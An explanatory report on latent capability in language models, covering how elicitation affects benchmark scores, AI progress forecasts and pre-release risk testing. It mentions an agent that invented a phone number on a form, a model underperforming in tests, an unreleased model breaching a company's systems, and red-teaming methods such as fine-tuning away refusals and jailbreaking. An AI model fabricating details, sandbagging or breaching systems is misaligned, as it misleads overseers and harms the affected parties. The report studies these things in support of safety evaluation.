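People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' requirement to approve the release, or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it had been given earlier. An automated benchmark might have recorded any of these obstacles as a failure to build and publish an app.

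The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on making and submitting the app. The rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for one of the forms, which Apple's approval of the app would not have revealed.

Human help can turn into teaching, just as a prompt can. Restarting a crashed program only removes an obstacle, but a person who corrects the agent's code supplies some of the ability the test is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend recording when, why and how people intervene. They also acknowledge that one success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only once in ten attempts could happen to succeed on the one researchers study.

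### Reporting how hard the tester tried

Readers need to know how researchers ran a test to judge whether a score is likely to be far below the model's best. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this information in 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. They could get the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and used a language model to extract the details.

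Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21 per cent stated whether that mode was on. Of those on models that could use tools, fewer than 6 per cent stated whether the model had any tools. Only 18 per cent of full-text papers gave the date of the test, and about 1 per cent disclosed every setting that applied.

Such omissions matter because small losses can accumulate. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that nine settings with independent effects, each preserving 90 per cent of a model's performance, would together preserve only 39 per cent. Real settings interact, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate for any particular paper.

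The audit also found that many papers still don't specify which ChatGPT model they tested. It classified GPT-3.5 or an older model as the strongest one tested in 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026, but only 207 of these named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others referred only to "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some may have tested a much better model.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with better elicitation. They also overstate METR's result. METR found that elicitation made at most about as much difference as changing the model version, but they write that it made a much larger difference.

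They propose a 13-item checklist for future papers. They think most papers could cover the essentials in two sentences that state the exact model, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. To estimate latent capability, a reader also needs to know the budget, the elicitation methods the researchers tried, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. Ye and colleagues, for instance, tested GPT-3.5's base model with at most three examples in the prompt, so their results can't show how much more it would have gained from ten or twenty.

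Even when scores have levelled off, another method may still raise them. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, which shows only that the same agents would have gained little from more tokens. Astra's results are a clearer example. With the standard harness, moving from medium to high effort added 16 points, the next step added fewer than 5, and the last added just over 3. Someone who had tried only that harness could reasonably have expected the score to level off in the sixties.

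## What latent capability means for forecasts of AI progress

Whether a measured elicitation gap should change a forecast depends on what the forecast is about: the ability of newly trained models, later improvements to existing models, or how many people use AI models. ChatGPT's launch looks quite different on each of these measures.

### ChatGPT on three measures

November 2022 was a fairly ordinary month for the capabilities of new models. ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model that was already months old, and GPT-4, a much larger advance, was still unreleased.

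ChatGPT is a better example of a later improvement to an existing model. Dialogue training made a GPT-3.5 model much easier to use and may have given it some new conversational skills.

The big change was in adoption, with more than a million people trying ChatGPT in five days.

API customers had been using a tuned GPT-3.5 model, `text-davinci-002`, since March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. A forecaster who recorded ChatGPT as a leap in the ability of new models would therefore get the timing wrong. Progress would appear to have stalled after GPT-3 in 2020 and then jumped in a single day, which would suggest that new abilities arrive without warning. A forecaster who judged `text-davinci-002` by its public impact would make the opposite mistake and conclude that little had happened that spring.

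### Converting an improvement into training compute

To include later improvements in a forecast, we need a way to compare them with the gains from training larger models. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting both into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. They called this the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in four steps:

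1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a prompt improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would have, the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is 5. The definition assumes that developers trained all the models as efficiently as possible for the compute they used.

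Davidson and colleagues looked for published results in which a smaller model with a technique beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments themselves. For example, on a set of language tests called SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The gain was therefore at least 175 ÷ 6.7, or about 26.

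The table gives some of their estimates, along with how much more computing each technique needs to produce an answer.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE | Over 26 | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Worked examples in the prompt | CoQA (questions in a conversation) | About 2 | – |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K | About 9 | Up to 10 times as much |
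| Training to use tools such as a calculator | Mathematics, facts and dates | Over 20 | No change |
| Training to use the same tools | Translation | None | No change |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | GSM8K | Over 26 | 200 times as much |
| InstructGPT's post-training | Human preference | Over 3,900 | No change |
| InstructGPT's post-training | Many standard language tests | None | No change |

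Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and some exceeded 20. Any fine-tuning usually used less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training.

A forecaster can express such a gain in years of growth in training compute:

years = log(compute-equivalent gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a technique improves a model as much as 10 times the training compute would, and developers use 5 times as much training compute each year. The technique is then equivalent to log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 years of compute growth. A technique equivalent to 5 times the compute would match one year of growth, and one equivalent to 20 times would match about 1.9 years. If compute grew only threefold each year, the tenfold gain would match about 2.1 years.

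A gain expressed in years of compute growth applies only to the ability the test measures. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as two years of compute growth would, but it won't help the model write a better legal letter.

### When the gain is misleading

A large compute-equivalent gain can mean that the technique works well or that extra training compute does little to improve scores on that test. InstructGPT's result on TruthfulQA seems to be an example of the second. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of over 130 because the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the full GPT-3, which was over 130 times as large. But Ouyang and colleagues had found that this small InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. If the scores are comparable, the small untuned model also beat the full GPT-3, so the same calculation would give a gain of over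 130 without any tuning.

The estimate for chain of thought is probably too high for a different reason. It comes from comparing versions of PaLM, and Google had trained the largest one on too little text for its size. A better-trained large model would have been harder for the smaller one to match. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought when they used data from newer models.

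Researchers who introduce a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. And if a task such as controlling laboratory equipment is impossible for a model without the technique, no amount of extra training compute would have the same effect, so the technique's benefit can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute.

Gains can change with model size too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reviewed improvements to language model design in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. It found that some helped models of all sizes, while others depended on the amount of compute, and it tested this on a small version of GPT-2. Similarly, chain of thought barely helped the smaller versions of GPT-3. A gain measured on one model may therefore be quite different for a model trained with 100 times the compute.

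### Why gains do not simply multiply

Three techniques each worth 10 times the compute might appear to be worth 1,000 times the compute together, or 4.3 years in the example above. Davidson and colleagues suspected the combined gain would be much lower, although few studies had measured techniques both separately and together.

One reason is that techniques often fix the same mistakes. If a model adds up a bill wrongly, it may get the right answer by using a calculator, working step by step, or taking the most common of 50 answers. Once one of these techniques fixes the mistake, adding the others doesn't improve the result on that problem.

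For example, Google's DeepMind added six techniques, one at a time, to a billion-parameter model for AlphaCode, its programming system. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7 per cent to 12.4 per cent by the fifth technique, then fell to 12.2 per cent after the sixth. Two of the earlier techniques had also lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain from all six at about 6.

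Combining techniques can also improve a model by more than the product of their separate gains. Longer reasoning may help little until a developer has trained the model to notice its mistakes, and that training may help little if the model has to answer at once. A forecaster therefore cannot safely multiply the separate gains and needs a measurement of the whole combination.

### How much later post-training added to old base models

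Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closest to directly testing how much capability remains to be found in old models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they asked what score a developer could expect after post-training, given the compute used in pretraining. They used existing results for about 5,000 models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and tested more than 2,000 models themselves.

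For each of six tests, they drew a curve that 98 per cent of the post-trained models should fall on or below:

attainable score = lowest score + range × S(a + b × log₁₀ compute)

S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so the curve flattens as scores approach a ceiling. To keep the curve near the top of the data, the fitting method penalised it about 49 times as heavily for falling below a model's score as for rising the same distance above it. The researchers did not use the best score at each level of compute because one outlier could distort the curve. For example, one small model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8 per cent.

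At 10^24 operations of pretraining compute, roughly three times the estimate for GPT-3, the attainable score was 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. It was 54 per cent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of later models on or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, more of the later models exceeded it. Base models without post-training were also furthest below the curve on these two tests, but were already close to it on MMLU-Pro.

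The leaderboard closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues divided later models into those built on base models the leaderboard already covered and those built on new ones. They plotted the two groups separately but did not give a figure for how much the old base models had improved. Overall, they found that the old curves still marked the upper limit of performance, except on MATH, where some models went well beyond it, mostly those with a lot of pretraining compute.

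A forecaster who expected another year of post-training to greatly improve existing open models would therefore have been wrong on most of these tests. But the curve already represents the best post-training of its time, so a model well below it could still have improved a great deal.

The leaderboard's scoring method could also hide improvements. On the four stable tests, it compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model cannot write out its reasoning first. MATH and IFEval require written answers. Training that teaches a model to reason at length would therefore show up mainly on MATH, even if it also helped with the science and logic questions in the other tests.

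Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest dates in their data. This gain can't all be ability that was latent in the old models, because some of the later models of that size were built on new and better base models.

### The "unhobbling" argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, emphasized later improvements in "I. From GPT-4 to AGI", part of his 2024 forecast *Situational Awareness*. He argued that by 2027 AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Training compute had been growing about threefold each year, and he estimated that better methods were also roughly tripling training efficiency each year. Four more years at those rates would give about 10,000 times as much effective compute. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was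 higher, about 100,000 times, with a range of 1,000 to a million. He thought this would produce another advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

He then added "unhobbling", his name for removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His examples included RLHF, which he called the "magic" of ChatGPT, chain of thought, tools, and software that lets a model work as an agent. He acknowledged that these gains were the hardest to measure, but thought they were at least roughly as large as those from compute or efficiency. He expected them to turn chatbots into something more like remote colleagues.

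The objection is that this counts some of the gains twice. GPT-2 was a base model, while the GPT-4 that impressed people had been through RLHF and could reason in steps. The advance between them therefore already included a great deal of unhobbling, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges in his own tally of the period. If compute and efficiency grow as much as they did then, about as much further unhobbling would be needed just to produce another advance of the same size.

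A simple equation shows what would justify adding more:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency × gain from post-training and elicitation

Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency stays the same. If the multiplier from post-training stays at 10, effective compute also grows fivefold, so post-training has made the models better throughout the year but hasn't sped up progress. If the multiplier doubles to 20, effective compute grows tenfold. A trend in the scores of released models already reflects the multiplier's past growth, so a forecaster should add to the trend only if they expect the multiplier to grow faster than before.

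### What existing trends already include

Trends in efficiency are harder to use because they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. This definition includes post-training if capability means scoring well on benchmarks, but mostly leaves it out if capability means predicting text accurately.

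Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three that put the improvement at roughly 3 to 4 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used an index of benchmark scores and estimated 60 times a year. It tracked the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far, and those models may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones. Adding a separate term for post-training to the 60-fold estimate would count some gains twice.

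Recent benchmark results provide a rough check on the whole argument. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, so Aschenbrenner was right to expect large gains from training models to reason for longer.

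GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023. At the old rate of 8 points a year, the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 154, but Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167. That 13-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate. A forecaster in 2023 would have done better by allowing for new kinds of post-training, although larger training runs and better base models may also have contributed to the faster pace.

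The same allowance would have made a later forecast worse. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and 13 months of progress at the faster rate gives about 166, almost exactly Astra's score. Adding an extra year of progress for abilities still to be elicited would have given 181. The test is not quite fair because Epoch AI estimated the faster rate partly from models released after GPT-5. But it illustrates how a trend comes to include the gains from a new technique once developers use it routinely.

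Reasoning models also make post-training harder to distinguish from a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining once accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, but newer kinds of post-training can use a significant share. A forecaster who counts that compute in the training total should not also treat the resulting improvement as an extra gain that took little compute.

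### When to add a term, and how wide to make it

The right adjustment depends on the trend the forecaster starts from.

| Starting point | Does it include post-training? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of newly released models | Yes | Nothing to the central estimate; a higher upper end if a new kind of training is likely |
| Pretraining compute or accuracy at predicting text | Mostly not | The gain from current post-training on the task in question |
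| The present score of one existing model | Only what its developer has already done | An allowance for later improvements |
| Number of users | Not directly | A separate estimate based on price, access and usefulness |

The allowance for latent capability in an existing model should start at zero. Most of Zhang and colleagues' curves hardly moved, and METR's work on a well-trained GPT-4 agent produced no statistically significant gain. For the upper end, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that early reasoning models' gains on three difficult science and mathematics tests were equivalent to those from about 10 times more pretraining compute. That figure is uncertain, because a compute-equivalent gain is hard to interpret when scores don't clearly improve with compute. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern among leading models on two of the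 three tests, MATH and a mock version of AIME.

A reasonable range for a model with good post-training is therefore a gain of 1 to 10, or up to 1.4 years of progress if training compute grows fivefold each year. A central guess of 3 equals about eight months. These figures are judgements and should vary with the task. For factual knowledge, the range should stay close to 1, since post-training adds little that pretraining left out. For mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically, an upper end of 30, or about two years, is easier to defend. The range should be wider still for a base model or one with weak post-training.

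The allowance for latent capability should also be larger for forecasts further ahead, because people need time to discover a technique that elicits the capability and use it on the model. Aschenbrenner reported that GPT-4's score on MATH rose from about 50 to 72 per cent in about a year after its release, and Schulman attributed the improvement to post-training. A forecast for the month after release should have allowed for much less improvement.

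## What latent capability means for judging risk before release

A developer who overlooks a model's latent capability may release a model that helps people do serious harm. OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem with ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal told Heaven that the team did not think of ChatGPT as "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already available and they knew it was "safe enough".

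### The safety argument at ChatGPT's launch

Agarwal's reasoning needs three premises:

1. Developers and their customers had used GPT-3.5 for months without serious harm.
2. ChatGPT could do nothing dangerous that GPT-3.5 could not.
3. A model that is safe with one group of users is safe with another.

Therefore, ChatGPT was safe enough to release.

OpenAI had some evidence that ChatGPT added no new dangers. Its staff and several outside groups tried to make the model misbehave, and Agarwal said that GPT-3.5 also produced every unwanted output they found. ChatGPT had also learned to refuse many requests. Schulman was most worried about made-up facts, but "limited evaluations" suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than other models. The overhang interpretation also supports the premise that ChatGPT added no new dangers.

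A model's safety record with one group of users is weak evidence that it will be safe with another. For most of 2022, OpenAI reviewed developers' applications before they could go live, so GPT-3.5 had built up much of its safety record under restrictions that did not apply to ChatGPT's users.

The number of users also matters. Suppose 50,000 people had used GPT-3.5 and none had done serious harm with it. When something never happens in n independent cases, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ n. Here that limit is 0.006 per cent, which would still allow up to 6,000 serious cases among 100 million users, assuming the new users resemble the old ones.

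We also can't learn from past use about abilities that nobody had found. A thief who needed an elaborate prompt to get a working program from the older model may have given up, whereas ChatGPT might write it at the first request. The two models could therefore have the same latent capability and still pose different risks. Heaven reported that, after the launch, people got ChatGPT to write code that steals credit card details. Leike said OpenAI had known that users could get around the model's refusals, but that it was very hard to foresee everything that would happen in the real world. In its launch post, OpenAI said it hoped for feedback on problems "that we are not already aware of".

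Agarwal's conclusion was probably right about catastrophic harm. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks, states that even the company's most advanced models of April 2025 were not yet capable enough to pose such risks in biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. GPT-3.5 was far weaker, which supports the conclusion better than its record with developers does.

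Comparing each model only with the last one can also let risk build up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent, each looks much like the one before, but the total risk rises by 63 per cent. OpenAI's framework partly avoids this by judging a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies instead measure some risks relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

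### Why a low score is not enough

A developer who claims that a model cannot do something dangerous needs an upper bound on the model's ability, but tests provide only a lower bound. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, calling any one-time test "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The claim therefore depends on two quantities that nobody can measure directly:

measured score + capability the tests missed + later improvements < dangerous level

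Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 per cent of a set of tasks, and it completes 40 per cent in tests. The developer can call it safe only if any capability the tests missed and later improvements together add less than 20 percentage points. This is often a reasonable assumption, but GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 36 points between two harnesses at the same effort setting.

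Some capability measures do not account for elicitation. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reported that OpenAI had proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. For instance, the sentence that Kojima and colleagues added to their prompts could not have changed the perplexity of `text-davinci-002` on a fixed text. OpenAI proposed using other tests alongside perplexity, and those tests would have to detect such gains.

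### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires testers to approximate everything a realistic attacker could get out of a model. They use the model's most capable settings, the best available software for running it as an agent, and a version that almost never refuses a test question on safety grounds. They also match their methods to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to publish. Because a model may underperform in tests, the framework also calls for either a method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

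OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had asked testers to fine-tune versions of a model for each kind of misuse, and it did not limit this to models with public weights. The later, narrower rule is defensible if attackers can only prompt the model, which assumes that nobody steals the weights. Testers also miss whatever fine-tuning would have revealed about the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* serve a similar purpose. The first versions of all three policies tied repeat testing to growth in effective compute. Later versions were mostly less strict.

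| Developer | When to test again: first version | When to test again: a later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: whenever effective compute more than doubled | 2025: before each major release, and "as needed" when elicitation methods improve |
| Anthropic | 2023: after a fourfold increase, and every three months | 2024, since replaced: after a fourfold increase or six months of better elicitation |
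| Google DeepMind | 2024: aimed for every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: regularly, with no fixed interval |

Anthropic's 2023 policy also included a safety margin, aiming for tests that would flag a model while it was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged could grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. That is enough for gradual progress, but a new post-training technique could exceed it, as Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for early reasoning models suggests. Testing every three months, regardless of compute growth, was meant to catch such improvements.

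It is harder to tell how large OpenAI's margin is. Under the 2025 framework, automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have become dangerous. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. This is consistent with treating scores as lower bounds only if the thresholds are low enough to allow for capabilities the tests missed. The framework does not specify how low they should be, and the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests.

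OpenAI also reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical, because Low and Medium had not affected its work in practice. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the lower levels still helped people think about how dangerous a model was. Without them, outsiders have less warning that a model is approaching High.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Better elicitation on a fixed list of dangers does little to reveal the untested abilities that worried Clark. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse.

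### Precaution when the tests are inconclusive

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability may apply the safeguards meant for it anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models.

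OpenAI did much the same with Astra on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

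Further testing settled the question within four weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate expert-led trials, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

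Precaution was right in this case, but it delayed work and raised computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold and estimates that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Precaution will sometimes cause such delays and expense for a model that turns out to be harmless.

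Testing just before release can also be too late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage, from research to internal use to public release.

### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

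In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. The models' refusals offered little protection, because anyone with the weights could train the models to stop refusing. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which used a method the researchers called malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. For cybersecurity, it practised hacking challenges in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden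 piece of text.

The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level in both fields. The researchers also compared it with other open models, including DeepSeek's R1. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

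This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for ChatGPT. The researchers actively looked for latent capability, using training methods that few attackers could match. The comparison with other open models was also strict, because those models had not been through the same malicious fine-tuning and would presumably have improved with it.

But part of the argument still resembles Agarwal's, because it relies on comparison with models people already had. The judgement that o3 was below High came from tests that could have missed something, and the researchers could use only the methods known in 2025.

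That last limitation matters more for open weights than for an API. OpenAI could withdraw `code-davinci-002` from its customers, but it can't recall copies of gpt-oss from people's computers. If someone discovers a better elicitation method, it will work on all of those copies. Chain-of-thought prompting appeared about two years after GPT-3. If a similar discovery brought out a dangerous ability in an open model, it would come too late to change the decision to release the model.

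Public weights also let independent researchers look for hidden abilities and prepare defences. For a weak model, this benefit may outweigh the risk, but the release still can't be undone.

### Suspicion without limit

One objection to this reasoning is that nobody can prove a hidden capability absent. If a model fails 100 tests, a critic can always suggest a better prompt, a longer run or a technique not yet invented. That argument would apply to any system, however simple, and would justify blocking every release. The lack of a test for an ability isn't evidence that the model has it, let alone that the ability is dangerous.

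Large possible harms make the problem worse. Precaution pays for itself when:

probability of danger > cost of precaution ÷ (harm × share of harm prevented)

A delay that costs $20 million and would prevent half of a $2 billion harm is worthwhile if the probability of that harm exceeds 2 per cent. If the harm is $2 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.002 per cent. Unless people have to give evidence for the probability, they can justify almost any precaution by imagining a big enough disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the related point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not establish the remaining steps.

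Tests can also exaggerate danger. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports 225 automated attempts to get harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A language model used to grade the answers classed 40 per cent of the attempts as successful, often because it misclassified neatly structured refusals as compliance. One of the researchers read the answers classed as successes and found no usable harmful content. For GPT-4o, the same check confirmed harmful content in 45.8 per cent of attempts. Only one person made these judgements, but automated graders using a published scale also rated GPT-4o's answers much more harmful than Claude's.

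In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues put a small model with 1.2 billion parameters into a program that searched for software flaws. The complete system found all nine flaws they had planted. When they removed the hand-built parts, the model alone produced no crash that confirmed a flaw, so it would have been wrong to attribute the original result to a latent ability of the model.

These mistakes affect policy. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak that amounted to asking a model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the comparison was the right one, because an elicited ability adds little risk if attackers can already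 get it elsewhere. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after testing Anthropic's safeguards.

The objection is strong against vague suspicions but much weaker against specific ones. No test could disprove the claim that "the model may have hidden abilities." But a developer can test the claim that "a skilled attacker with $10,000 and two weeks could raise the model's score from 40 to 60" by giving a team that much money and time and seeing whether it succeeds.

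Failed attempts should then count as evidence. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent probability that a model has a particular hidden ability, and that each of three methods would find it 60 per cent of the time if it were there. If all three fail independently, the probability falls to:

(0.2 × 0.4³) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8) ≈ 1.6 per cent

If the methods all miss the same things, the second and third add nothing to the first, and it falls only to about 9 per cent. Three different approaches are therefore much more informative than three versions of the same prompt.

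### Evidence that should change the estimate

A developer or regulator could use the table as a guide for adjusting an estimate of hidden dangerous capability, once they have named the ability and the attacker's budget.

| Evidence | Change to the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are still rising when testers run out of time or money | Raise | The tests stopped before reaching a limit |
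| A few demonstrations produce a large gain, but not in a comparable model | Raise | The model probably had most of the ability already |
| A new technique has greatly improved similar models | Raise | It will probably work on this one too |
| The model can do each step of the task but not the whole | Raise | It may need only a little training to combine them |
| Fine-tuning and several different harnesses all level off at a low score | Lower | The methods are unlikely to share one blind spot |
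| Independent experts with full access and a reward for success also fail | Lower | They may try things that the developer did not |
| The model lacks essential knowledge, and attackers could not easily supply it | Lower | Post-training adds little factual knowledge |
| Many people have used the model for other things without incident | Hardly change | They had no reason to look for the ability |

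GPT-3.5's record with developers belongs mostly in the last row. It would have been stronger evidence if some of those developers had been skilled, free to use the model as they liked, and trying to misuse it.

Evidence that lowers the estimate also goes out of date, because it depends on the elicitation methods available at the time. The estimate should therefore include its date and the methods the testers tried. When a substantially better method appears, the developer should repeat the tests on every model still in use, including old ones it no longer considers advanced.
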